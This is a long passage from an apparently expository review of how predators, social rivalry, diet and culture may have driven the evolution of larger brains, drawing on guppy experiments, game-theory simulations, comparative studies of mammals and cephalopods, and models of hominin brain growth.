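Guppies often swim towards a predator to look at it, which biologists call predator inspection. The fish can learn whether the predator is about to attack, but it risks being eaten. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, tested whether brain size changes this behaviour. They used 336 fish from the same lines, in 144 groups of one, two or four. Each group spent 20 minutes with a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid and, separately, 20 minutes with an upside-down coffee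 mug.

The guppies distinguished the lure from the mug. No fish inspected the mug in 83% of the trials that used it, compared with 18% for the lure. Large-brained females inspected the lure less often and for less time than small-brained females, although they were just as active overall. In pairs, they also kept further away from it. Males from the large-brained and small-brained lines did not differ, but both rarely came close to the lure, so a difference would have been harder to detect.

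Van der Bijl and colleagues suggest that large-brained females judge danger better or need less information to reach the same conclusion. If so, they could learn what they need to know while taking fewer risks, which would explain their better survival in the streams. Timidity is an alternative explanation for some of this behaviour, but it fits less well with earlier tests in which large-brained fish explored more and had a weaker hormonal response to stress. Because the lure could not attack, the experiment does not show that the females who inspected less had judged the risk correctly, or that inspecting less explains the better survival in the streams.

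*Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment on how quickly guppies escape danger. It used different lines, bred for the size of the telencephalon, a part of the forebrain involved in learning and memory. After five generations, telencephalon volume differed by about 10%. The researchers released 121 shoals of eight fish into a Y-shaped maze with a model pike cichlid in one arm. Most of a shoal reached the safe arm after an average of 50 seconds in the large-telencephalon lines and 75 seconds in the others. Both kinds of fish chose equally well, with about six and a half of the eight going to the safe arm first.

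The faster shoals also swam faster in the maze. Boussard and colleagues argue that quicker decisions caused this, because the same shoals had swum at similar speeds in an open tank. But a delay of 50 or 75 seconds is much longer than a predator's strike, and no fish were eaten in the maze.

### Different predators in wild streams

If predators select for larger brains, wild guppies that live with more predators should tend to have them. Kotrschal, Deacon and colleagues (2017), in *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild*, compared ten females from each of 16 similar sites in Trinidad. Repeated surveys over five years had recorded the total weight of each main predator at every site. The results depended on the predator:

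| Predator | How it hunts | Guppy brains where it was more abundant |
|---|---|---|
| Freshwater prawns | Ambush | Larger overall, with a larger telencephalon |
| Wolf fish | Ambush, mostly from dusk to dawn | Larger optic tectum, which processes vision |
| Blue acara | Pursuit by day | Smaller olfactory bulbs, which process smell, and smaller hypothalamus |
| Pike cichlid | Mostly pursuit by day | No clear difference |

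A larger visual region makes sense for a fish that has to spot a camouflaged predator in poor light. But wild guppies living with pike cichlids showed only a weak tendency to have larger brains, even though the presence of this predator had favoured large-brained females in the artificial streams. Overall brain size had no detectable link with the number of fish species at a site, although more species should make avoiding predators more complicated. Some of the associations may be chance findings, since the researchers compared several predators with seven measures of the brain.

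Reyes, Bittar and colleagues (*Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations*, 2022) found that relative brain size varied with both predation risk and habitat across 18 guppy populations in Colombia, where people introduced the species in the 20th century. They estimated risk by counting the kinds of predator present, so their measure does not show how many guppies each predator ate.

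Another problem with wild comparisons is that a guppy's brain can change during its life. Male guppies raised with the scent of predators develop heavier brains even if no predator ever touches them. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate this effect from selection. In each tank, 180 ordinary laboratory guppies lived with a close relative of the pike cichlid found in Trinidad. Another 32 lived in clear containers alongside, where they could see and smell the predator but not be caught. When roughly 15% of the unprotected fish were left, the researchers compared their brains with those of the protected fish.

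The results were less consistent than in the artificial streams. Among large females, survivors had larger brains for their size than protected fish, but among small females, survivors had smaller ones. This suggests that the benefit of a large brain depends on body size. Males showed no difference, and neither sex showed differences in particular brain regions. The lack of regional differences is consistent with the survey of wild streams, which had not linked pike cichlids to any particular region. Vega-Trejo and colleagues caution that the protected fish lived in a smaller space, which may have affected their growth.

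An experiment that reduced predation fits this explanation less well. In 2008 and 2009, researchers moved guppies from a stream with pike cichlids to four streams without them. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, examined their descendants after eight or nine years in the streams and at least two further generations in the laboratory. Relative brain size had risen by about 12% in two of the populations, although they had expected it to fall because the fish no longer needed to avoid the cichlids. It was 6% higher in the third population and 2% lower in the fourth, but neither difference was statistically significant.

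Mitchell and colleagues think that plentiful food in the new streams may have let the guppies sustain large brains for a while. Their result makes it hard to infer a population's history of predation from its brain size, though it does not rule out strong selection for large brains where predators are common. *Predator-prey interactions as drivers of cognitive evolution*, a 2025 preprint by Wooster, Whiting and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that heavy predation enlarges guppies' brains, although the brains grew after predation fell.

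The relationship between predation and brain size also varies among Trinidadian killifish. *Coordinated evolution of brain size, structure, and eye size in Trinidadian killifish* reports that fish from sites without predators had brain regions 11% to 22% wider than fish from sites with predators, even when researchers raised both under the same conditions. *Increased juvenile predation is not associated with evolved differences* reports no overall difference in adult brain size where predators mainly threaten the young.

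### Smaller families and faster lives

The guppy lines show some of the drawbacks of large brains. Large-brained fish produced about 15% fewer offspring than small-brained fish. Reyes and colleagues also list smaller guts and a weaker innate immune response among the drawbacks found in these lines.

Large-brained females were 50.2 / 43.6 = 1.15 times as likely as small-brained females to survive the experiment. If they also had 15% fewer offspring, their advantage would disappear (1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98), which shows why better survival alone is not enough for larger brains to spread. This is only an illustration, because 13 weeks in a tank is not a lifetime and the balance would change with the number of predators.

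The artificial streams supplied so much food that they may also have hidden part of the disadvantage of a large brain. In the wild, a large-brained fish might have to spend more time feeding in the open to meet its brain's energy needs. But it might also find food more efficiently, in which case the experiment underestimated its advantage.

Enlarging only one part of the brain may require smaller trade-offs than enlarging the whole brain. Boussard and colleagues report that researchers had found no reduction in gut size or number of offspring in the lines with a larger telencephalon. But males in those lines had smaller optic tecta by the fifth generation, so some of the trade-off may have been with another part of the brain.

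Researchers bred all these lines by selecting fish for brain size. Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, instead used lines selected by predation. For three generations, researchers bred only from guppies that had survived exposure to a pike cichlid, and compared their descendants with lines that had seen and smelled the predator but were protected from it. They then tested 50 females on a task in which one of two coloured discs hid food that the fish could reach. Before each attempt, the fish watched a video of another guppy choosing either the right disc or the wrong one.

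Selection by a predator had not made the fish better learners overall. Eighteen of 26 females from the predator-selected lines learned the task, compared with 20 of 24 from the control lines, not a significant difference. Among those that learned, control fish took 1.8 times as many trials after watching bad examples as after watching good ones, while predator-selected fish took about the same number either way. The predator-selected fish may have corrected their mistakes faster or paid less attention to the videos. Each group contained only about ten successful learners, too few to tell which explanation is right.

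Females from the predator-selected lines also reproduced earlier and had more young, whereas breeding for large brains reduced family size. A guppy in a dangerous stream can leave descendants by avoiding predators for longer or by breeding before one catches it, and breeding early may not require much intelligence.

### Whether predators' brains respond

Evidence about the predators comes mostly from comparisons between species. Kondoh (2010), in *Linking learning adaptation to trophic interactions*, collected brain and body sizes for 623 predator-prey pairs drawn from 277 species of fish. If larger brains in predators select for larger brains in prey, and vice versa, then predators with large brains for their body size should tend to eat prey that also have relatively large brains. They did, but the correlation was only 0.28, so relative brain size in one group accounted for about 8% of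 the variation in the other.

Jerison had found that mammalian carnivores tended to have larger brains for their size than their prey. Kondoh's fish showed the reverse pattern. The predator had the relatively larger brain in only 34% of pairs, and its relative brain size was on average 0.71 times that of its prey. Kondoh suggests that the life-dinner principle may explain this, since the prey has more to lose. But the principle holds only under certain conditions, and Kondoh's data do not show whether these fish met them.

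The correlation could also have arisen without an arms race. A complicated habitat such as a reef might favour larger brains in all the fish that live there, predators and prey alike. Edmunds et al. (2016) found that fish higher in a lake's food web had larger brains, and suggested that these help predators move flexibly between habitats in search of food. This would benefit predators even if their prey never became cleverer. Many species also appear in several of the 623 pairs, so the pairs are not 623 independent pieces of evidence.

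Wooster and colleagues propose a two-way race in their Predatory Intelligence Hypothesis. They predict, for example, that predators that hunt many kinds of prey with different defences will be more intelligent. There is some direct evidence on the prey's side. For instance, pheasants with better spatial memory are better at avoiding predators. But Wooster and colleagues knew of no study that tested how a predator's cognitive abilities affect its hunting success.

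The guppy experiments support only half of the co-evolutionary loop. A predator can select for larger brains in its prey, at least in female guppies with plenty of food, but nobody has shown that cleverer guppies then select for cleverer pike cichlids. The cichlids in the artificial streams were caught in the wild and did not breed during the experiment, so they could not evolve. To test the other half, researchers could keep some cichlids with large-brained guppies and others with small-brained ones, breed from the most successful hunters in each group, and see whether their descendants' brains or hunting skills diverged.

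## Rivalry within groups in models and in comparisons of species

The pike cichlids could not evolve in response to the guppies, but rivals within a species evolve together. If a gene that helps a monkey outwit its neighbours spreads, the next generation faces cleverer neighbours. The competitive form of the social intelligence hypothesis relies on this symmetric race.

### A rival who also thinks

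Until the 1980s, most researchers thought that intelligence had evolved to solve physical problems, such as finding food and noticing danger, and that complex societies were a by-product. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes a few early dissenters. Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested in 1953 that the social manoeuvring of male baboons might select for intelligence. Alison Jolly made a similar suggestion in 1966 after watching lemurs, which were highly social but seemed inept with objects. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey knew how well captive monkeys handled experimenters' gadgets, but he could see nothing nearly as challenging in their natural environment. In 1976 he argued that their hardest problems came from living with each other.

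As monkeys get better at outwitting rivals, the rivals also become harder to outwit because they belong to the same evolving population, whereas nuts do not become harder to crack as monkeys get better at cracking them. If most members of a group can anticipate one move, an individual that can anticipate two has an advantage, but the advantage disappears once most can anticipate two.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the early theory papers and newer field studies in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the competitive version its name. The name can mislead, because Byrne and Whiten included friendship, reconciliation and alliances, just as Machiavelli advised his prince to be kind and generous for as long as it paid. Monkeys groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights. Monkeys also deceive each other. One young monkey saw an adult monopolizing good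 food and screamed as if attacked. Its mother chased the adult away, and the youngster got the food.

Byrne thinks that most of this requires fairly modest abilities. An animal has to recognize individuals, remember their ranks, their alliances and who has helped it, and learn new tactics quickly. It does not need to have any idea what another animal is thinking. A social arms race could therefore produce better memory and perception long before it produced anything like mind-reading.

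### Neural networks that play cooperative games

A verbal argument cannot show that the benefits of outwitting others would outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested whether they do, using simulated individuals, each controlled by a small artificial neural network. The network's inputs were the individual's and its partner's payoffs from the previous round, and its output was the probability that the individual would cooperate in the next. Between input and output, the network could have up to ten neurons that did calculations and up to ten that stored the earlier states of those neurons, which gave it a memory. Each of these neurons reduced the individual's fitness. An individual with none of them always cooperated or always defected.

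Populations of 50 played one of two games, in which each individual met every other for repeated rounds:

| What happens in a round | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 1 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector | 2 for the cooperator, 8 for the defector |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |

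In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In the snowdrift game, an individual facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In a population of 50 playing this game, the two moves have equal payoffs when 23% of individuals cooperate, so some cooperation persists even without memory.

Individuals had more offspring if their average payoff, minus a penalty for their neurons, was higher. Mutations changed the connections and added or removed neurons. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations. Many networks evolved strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or Pavlov, which repeats a move that earned a high payoff. Some forgave a first defection, while others cooperated at first and then began to cheat.

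The researchers measured selection for intelligence by how closely fitness correlated with the number of neurons in each generation. In the snowdrift game, this selection was stronger when more of the population played like tit-for-tat or Pavlov, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative below that level, where there was less cooperation for these strategies to reward. While cooperation was rare, less generous strategies that still responded to their partners' behaviour favoured extra neurons.

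In this arms race, one side's gain is not always the other's loss, because both players do better if both cooperate. Extra neurons are beneficial because they help an individual cooperate with cooperators and avoid being exploited by cheats. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship could even hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives may do well enough by cooperating unconditionally. McNally and Jackson (2013) went on to argue in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* that cooperation can also encourage deceit.

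As the networks gained neurons, average cooperation fell somewhat in the prisoner's dilemma and hardly changed in the snowdrift game, though it varied more widely in both. Responsive strategies first made cooperation common. Unconditional cooperators, which needed fewer neurons, could then spread, and defectors could then exploit them. Selection for intelligence was strongest as cooperation began to recover, so it rose and fell with these cycles. The model shows that rivals can select for larger networks, but it does not show that the networks would keep growing indefinitely, and it allowed only 20 of the neurons that carried a fitness penalty.

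### Food finders and thieves

Animals that feed in groups can search for food themselves (producing) or take what others have found (scrounging). *An arms race between producers and scroungers* (Arbilly, Weissman and colleagues, 2014) uses equations and simulations to study what happens when scroungers can evolve to outsmart producers and producers can evolve to prevent theft.

Arms races between stealing and preventing theft were short and had little effect on cognition when the two tactics relied on separate mental abilities, but they were stable and lasted a long time when one general ability helped with both. This makes sense if maintaining an ability uses resources. Once producers become good at protecting food, theft yields less and scroungers become rarer, so a specialized defence becomes less useful. A general ability stays useful because an animal can use it in either role.

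This connects two of the five steps from a race to intelligence, because a race may last longer if the ability it favours is useful for more than one task. But Arbilly and colleagues built the general ability into one version of the model and did not show that it would evolve from specialized abilities. Their model did not need ranks or alliances, so the argument could apply to many animals with simple social lives.

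Wild great tits fit the model only partly. In *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017) studied five groups of birds at feeders that the birds had to learn to use. Within four weeks, the birds had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals tended to keep the same role over three years. Slower learners were more likely to scrounge, so scrounging looks more like a fallback for birds that have not mastered the task than a way for clever birds to outsmart others.

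### Strategies that spread among males

In the third model, a male can also gain from strategies that others invent. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulated groups of about 50 to 150 individuals in which males competed for mates. Males occasionally invented new strategies for winning contests, and other males could learn them. Genes controlled learning ability (how easily a male learned a strategy) and cerebral capacity (how many strategies his brain could hold). More effective strategies tended to be harder to learn.

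A male's chance of winning depended on the difference between the total value of his strategies and the total value of his rival's. A strategy that both males knew therefore gave neither an advantage, just as height stops helping a tree when its neighbours are equally tall. In the standard version, a male who won every contest could mate with ten females.

Both traits also reduced the chance of surviving to adulthood, according to the formula

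survival = exp(−½ × [(a/2)² + (k/2)²])

where a is learning ability and k is cerebral capacity as a share of the maximum, both between 0 and 1. An individual with neither trait is certain to survive this stage. If both traits are at their maximum, the chance is exp(−0.25), or 78%.

All the simulations began with both traits at zero, and little happened for thousands of generations. Neither the ability to learn strategies nor the capacity to store them is useful without the other, so a mutation in only one trait lowers survival. Eventually a mutation in one trait persisted by chance until a mutation in the other appeared. With values that Gavrilets and Vose considered realistic, this took about 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Both traits then rose rapidly in what they call a cognitive explosion, and reached high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

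In one set of simulations, brains grew larger when the most successful males could have more mates. When these males could have 20 mates, average capacity reached 57.0 strategies and learning ability reached 0.36. When they could have only five, the figures were 47.5 and 0.30. The survival risk from a larger brain was small compared with the possible gain in mates. Even in the intermediate case of ten mates, the formula gives an individual with average traits a roughly 90% chance of surviving. The risk kept learning ability well below its maximum, but capacity came close to the limit of 64 strategies that the researchers had set. The simulations therefore do not show where capacity would have stopped growing without that limit.

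The arms race produced brains that could hold more strategies, but the strategies themselves became simpler during the explosion. Simple strategies spread from male to male faster, although complex ones gave their users a bigger advantage. Gavrilets and Vose designed the model to test whether this kind of race could plausibly explain the early growth of the human brain. They left out strategies that harm their users and competition between females. They suggest that a brain built for social contests could later help with tools, language or a changing environment, but the simulated males never faced any such problem.

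### Do social species have larger brains?

If social life selects for intelligence, lineages that became more social should tend to have evolved larger brains. Pérez-Barbería and colleagues looked for this pattern in 206 species of primates, carnivores and hoofed mammals in *Evidence for coevolution of sociality and relative brain size* (2007). Changes in sociality and relative brain size were closely correlated in all three groups. But either could also change without the other, which seems to have happened especially often in carnivores.

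Two years later, John Finarelli and John Flynn examined carnivores more closely, using 289 land species, about half of them extinct. According to a museum press release, *Smart and social?* (2009), the correlation in the earlier data disappeared when they removed the dog family. Bears, small cats and weasels have large brains but are mostly solitary, while meerkats are social and have small brains. Dogs' brains began to grow about 10 million years ago, but it is unclear whether pack living favoured larger brains or larger brains made pack living easier.

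Results also depend on which brain region is measured. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports no link between sociality and whole-brain size, but more social carnivores had a relatively larger cerebrum, which includes the neocortex, and a relatively smaller cerebellum. Measuring only the whole brain can miss such differences because they partly cancel out.

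Diet and home range are alternatives to sociality as explanations of brain size. *Why big brains?* compared all three in 83 primates and 85 carnivores, scoring each model on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for extra variables. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 6 counts as strong evidence. For whole-brain size in primates, the best social model scored −184.2 and the best ecological model, based on the variety of foods a species eats, scored −190.8. The best model overall, at −208.5, combined group size and variety of foods with length of pregnancy, age at weaning and lifespan.

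Group size therefore seems to matter only a little in primates. In this combined model, doubling group size goes with a brain about 3% larger, and a model with no social variables did nearly as well. Sociality did even worse at predicting the relative size of the neocortex, the region where an effect is most expected under the theory. Social cohesion alone accounted for about 8% of the variation, compared with 48% for diet and home range together. In carnivores, social and ecological models were about equally good at predicting whole brain size, but sociality was not in any of the best models. Michaud and colleagues tried two measures of social life, and neither was in their best model for carnivores as a whole.

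These variables are hard to separate. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found that most measures of primates' social life and ecology vary together closely enough to form a single component. A larger group needs more food and may have to travel further to find it, so adding home range to an analysis can remove some of the effect of group size. Cause and effect can also run both ways. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* suggests this is one reason research on social causes has lagged behind research on ecological ones.

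Measuring what animals can do gives better support for the hypothesis than measuring brains alone. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined many earlier studies and found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition, whether the studies compared different species, members of one species or animals raised in different conditions. Most of the studies covered primates, other mammals and birds. Comparisons within a species are especially useful because they avoid many of the other differences between species such as bears and meerkats. Byrne cites a study of Australian magpies in which birds from larger groups learned better, and better learners reproduced more successfully. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports a similar pattern for brain size within wild fish species.

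Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish show that large brains can evolve without much social life. Most are short-lived and solitary, and some eat their own kind. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the sea floor, where food is plentiful but habitats are complex. They found no link between brain size and their measures of sociality. They also review earlier studies, which found that solitary reptiles had larger relative brains than social ones, and that whales and dolphins living in mid-sized groups had the largest brains.

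Great apes are another case that social competition does not easily explain. They appear to understand something of what others know or want, but several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape, and orangutans are relatively solitary. Byrne points out that apes stand out more for their skill in handling food and tools, and he no longer thinks social competition can fully explain differences in intelligence between species.

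### Why animals live with their rivals

Dunbar and Shultz (2017) raise a deeper objection in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* They ask why any animal would join a close-knit group if its companions are going to exploit it. Loose herds would offer plenty of opportunities for exploitation, so antelope and other hoofed mammals that gather on rich pastures should behave like Machiavellians and have large brains, but they do not. Exploitation also tends to break groups apart. Dunbar and Shultz think it is more likely a consequence of living in large groups than the reason for them.

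One reply is that groups have other benefits. Humphrey assumed that animals lived together for reasons such as protection from predators, so the hypothesis only has to explain what happens once they do. Dunbar's later work supports this. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) compared 31 pairs of primates and linked larger brains to the use of large groups, rather than large bodies, as the main defence against predators. Brains grew substantially only in species that also ate more fruit, which Dunbar interprets as a way of meeting the extra energy demand. Predators could therefore keep a group together while its members compete with one another.

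Byrne's account also suggests an answer to the example of herds, because he expects social life to be demanding only when animals know each other as individuals and treat each other differently. A temporary herd on a pasture does not satisfy this condition. McNally's simulated players satisfied it in a simple way, because they met the same partner repeatedly. Remembering that a partner cheated is useful only if the two will meet again.

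These replies explain how rivalry could persist in a group, but they do not show that rivalry enlarged the brain. Dunbar and Shultz think the harder problem is keeping a group coordinated and together. They point out that birds and mammals that form lasting pairs tend to have larger brains than other members of their orders, although each animal in a pair has only one companion to outwit. A correlation between sociality and brain size would fit either explanation.

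Evidence about deception is more specific to rivalry. Primates with a relatively larger neocortex deceive each other more often, but this may be a result of having large brains rather than the reason they evolved. Another test is to compare species with different kinds of society. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* reports that macaque species with strict hierarchies differ in temperament from far more tolerant ones, but are similarly able to work out what others know or want. If rivalry had favoured this ability, the stricter species might be expected to be better at it.

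## Rivals, food and culture as explanations of the human brain

Many primates live in groups with their rivals, but the brain roughly tripled in size only in the human lineage. If rivalry explains this growth, human rivals must have differed in some way from those of other primates.

### Four million years of brain growth

Four million years ago, human ancestors were australopiths, which walked upright but had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (Flinn, Geary and Ward, 2005) gives brain volumes of 343 to 560 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, 510 to 740 for *Homo habilis* and 600 to 1,057 for early *Homo erectus*. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) gives about 1,300 to 1,500 for Neanderthals and early modern humans.

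Bodies grew too, which explains part of the increase. But *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that relative brain size also rose, from about twice the size expected for the body to more than five times. The modern brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so a larger brain must have brought benefits that made up for the extra energy it used.

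Fossils contradict Darwin's suggestion that tool use and intelligence drove each other and eventually led to upright walking. Upright walking came at least two million years before the first large increase in brain size. Tools also came before that increase, by at least a million years according to Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022) in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*.

### When other people became the main danger

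The biologist Richard Alexander argued that humans became "their own principal hostile force of nature". His explanation begins with ecological dominance. Flinn and colleagues define this as a weakening of selection from outside causes, such as climate, predators and food shortage, relative to selection from members of the same species. A species can be successful without being dominant in this sense. Cold viruses are everywhere, but they evolve mainly in response to their hosts. Lions have little to fear from predators, but hunger may still affect the evolution of their brains more than other lions do.

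As human ancestors became better at feeding and protecting themselves, their populations grew. They then competed with each other for food, land and mates, and did better if they had allies. A strong coalition gave its neighbours a reason to form a stronger one. Within each coalition, members also had to keep track of who might change sides. As in the Machiavellian account of monkeys, individuals needed more intelligence to compete as their rivals became cleverer.

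Flinn and colleagues argue that this race lacked the outside limits that stop other arms races. Male guppies with brighter tails attract more females but also more predators, and a hunting party soon gains little from extra members. Alliances that compete with other alliances can keep growing. This removes a limit on the size of coalitions, but the energy brains need still limits their size.

Chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and orcas also form coalitions, so the explanation attributes human uniqueness to an unusual combination of conditions. Human ancestors were freer from outside dangers, and men and women formed lasting pairs within groups that contained several men. A man's allies were therefore also his possible rivals for a mate. Gorillas usually avoid this problem by having one breeding male in a group, and chimpanzees avoid it by not forming lasting pairs.

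Flinn and colleagues derive several predictions:

- Ecological dominance should appear before brain growth or at the same time.
- Lasting pairs and male coalitions should not appear before brain growth.
- Selection for intelligence should be strongest in rich, crowded environments, not in harsh ones.
- Brain size need not jump whenever people find better ways to get food.

Much of the evidence fits. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, had smaller jaws and teeth than australopiths, ate more meat and used tools more regularly. It or its close relatives soon spread as far from Africa as Georgia and Java. Males and females also became more similar in size, which in living primates tends to go with monogamy and male coalitions. People were using spears by 400,000 years ago and bows by about 12,000 years ago, without matching jumps in brain volume. All the other human-like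 species died out, as one might expect if humans competed most strongly with their closest relatives.

The first prediction is hard to falsify, however, because it allows dominance to come either before brain growth or with it. Flinn and colleagues also acknowledge that better food when the brain first grew supports hunting and foraging explanations, and that the data often do not allow strong or direct tests. Slurink (1995), in *Was homo erectus an ecological dominant species?*, accepts Alexander's general idea but thinks ecological dominance probably came later, with the larger-brained *Homo heidelbergensis*. If so, the brain had already roughly doubled before the proposed race began.

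### Paying for a brain with food

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a model that predicts brain and body weight in kilograms. Each simulated individual is a female who divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to get more energy. Mutations change how much energy goes to each tissue at each age, and evolution stops when no mutant can leave more offspring.

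An individual can try to get food alone, with a partner, in competition with one other individual, or with a partner in competition with another pair. Apart from help from her mother, her chance of success is

success = c / (c + d)

where c is competence, which rises with skill, and d is difficulty. When she forages, d is fixed. When she competes, d is her opponent's competence, which evolves.

With the model's published values, competence is e^(0.6 × skill) and the difficulty of foraging is 1.15. Skill is measured in terabytes, and an adult human in the model has 3.92, which gives a competence of about 10.5. She succeeds at foraging alone 10.5 / (10.5 + 1.15) = 90% of the time, compared with 47% for someone with no skill. Against an equally skilled rival, she succeeds 50% of the time, however skilled they both are.

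A slight increase in skill still raises her chance of success almost three times as much against that rival as in foraging. As with the tall trees, each individual therefore gains by getting a little further ahead, but competition gives the population no more energy to fuel its brains.

González-Forero and Gardner tried mixtures of the four kinds of challenge to see which came closest to producing an adult woman's brain of about 1.3 kg and body of about 50 kg. The best mixture produced a brain of 1.276 kg.

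| Challenge | Share in the best mixture | What more of it does to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% | Harder challenges favour a larger brain |
| With a partner against nature | 30% | Makes it smaller |
| Against another individual | About 0% | Makes it larger or smaller, depending on how much further learning helps |
| With a partner against another pair | 10% | Usually makes it smaller, but shrinks the body more |

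These shares describe how individuals get their food, not how much each factor contributed to the size of the human brain. Cooperation makes up 30%, but it reduces brain size because individuals can rely on a partner's skills. Competition between pairs makes up 10% and usually reduces brain size too, probably for the same reason. In earlier work with the same model, solitary challenges alone had produced brains and bodies about the size of Neanderthals', which were larger than those of modern humans.

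Despite the 0%, rivalry between individuals did enlarge brains in some versions of the model, but it also made bodies smaller than real human ones. More frequent competition sometimes set off arms races in brain size, which either cycled or collapsed. Once rivals had large brains, getting energy became so difficult that individuals did better to stop growing and reproduce early.

The test favours food in one respect, because González-Forero and Gardner chose several uncertain values, including the energy needed for learning, to make simulated growth match human growth when individuals faced only solitary challenges. They then kept those values when they added social challenges. They considered this a reasonable starting point because energy is probably the main limit on brain size, but a fairer test would choose the values again for each mixture of challenges.

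The model also leaves out much of what Alexander had in mind. Its largest coalition has two members. Everyone has the same risk of death and there are no males, so a rival can take food but cannot kill anyone or win a mate. The model also assumes that the same skills work for foraging, cooperation and contests.

### Growth without direct selection for brain size

The 2018 model could calculate the end point of evolution but not the path to it. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) also simulated the path, starting with brains and bodies like those of australopiths. The simulated brain evolved to human size without direct selection for a larger brain or greater skill.

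In this model, the chance of survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Direct selection therefore acts only on follicles. The brain evolves because some mutations change both brain size and the number of follicles. For brain size at a given age, the rule is roughly

change in brain size ∝ sum over ages of (genetic covariance with follicle number × selection on follicle number)

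The covariance is positive if mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to add follicles. As an invented example, suppose the covariance is −1 in youth and +4 later, and selection on follicles is 2 in youth and 1 later. The sum of their products is (−1 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 2, so the brain evolves to be larger. If both covariances were zero, its size would not change.

González-Forero found this pattern in the simulation, where the covariance was negative early in life and positive later. A likely reason is that a girl who spends energy on her brain has less left for early reproduction, but her skills bring in more energy when she is older.

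González-Forero treats a condition as a cause if changing it in the simulation changes the outcome. Brains grew from australopith to human size when he gave individuals more solitary challenges and let them keep benefiting from further learning. These changes affected how bodies develop, and so which mutations could increase the number of follicles, but they did not create selection for brain size.

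Although the model has no direct selection for brain size, brains still help individuals leave more offspring by supplying energy for reproduction. A model of cheetahs in which fitness depended only on the number of cubs would likewise have no direct selection for fast legs, even if faster mothers fed more cubs. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the absence of direct selection follows from how the model defines survival and fertility. They call the human brain a by-product in this model, but there would be direct selection if larger brains helped people survive attacks.

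The outcome also depends on the ancestors. A population that starts with small bodies can lose its brains almost entirely under conditions that otherwise produce human brains. González-Forero concludes that the model shows why the human brain could have evolved, but not why it did.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the simulated paths with fossils. The path to modern humans fits fairly well, but the simulated brain of *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final size about a million years too early if each step of the simulation lasts 11,500 years, as they assume. On the path to *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling. The model does better on childhood, since smaller-brained species reach adult brain size earlier, at two to three years in *Homo habilis* compared with after twelve in modern humans.

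### Brains that grow with what people know

Human-sized brains evolved in these models only when individuals who were already highly skilled still benefited from learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible, because a skilled person can go on learning from what others have discovered. Their model does not include this process, but other researchers have made it their main explanation for the size of the human brain.

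In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) assume that larger brains have biological drawbacks, that they can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps their owners survive or have more offspring. The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, who know nothing and can learn only by themselves. Their descendants can evolve to copy their parent and, during a longer childhood, more knowledgeable adults.

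Copying preserves discoveries that would otherwise be lost when their discoverers died. As knowledge accumulates, there is more to learn, so larger brains and better copying become more useful, and these allow more knowledge to accumulate. Unlike in an arms race, one person's gain need not reduce the value of another's; for example, a way of finding water can work however many people know it.

This feedback is hard to start, which may explain why it is rare. Copying is useless until somebody knows something worth copying, and it must be accurate enough to preserve that knowledge. Learners also need access to several people who know different amounts. The process can reverse, because a population that loses knowledge or copies less accurately can no longer support such large brains.

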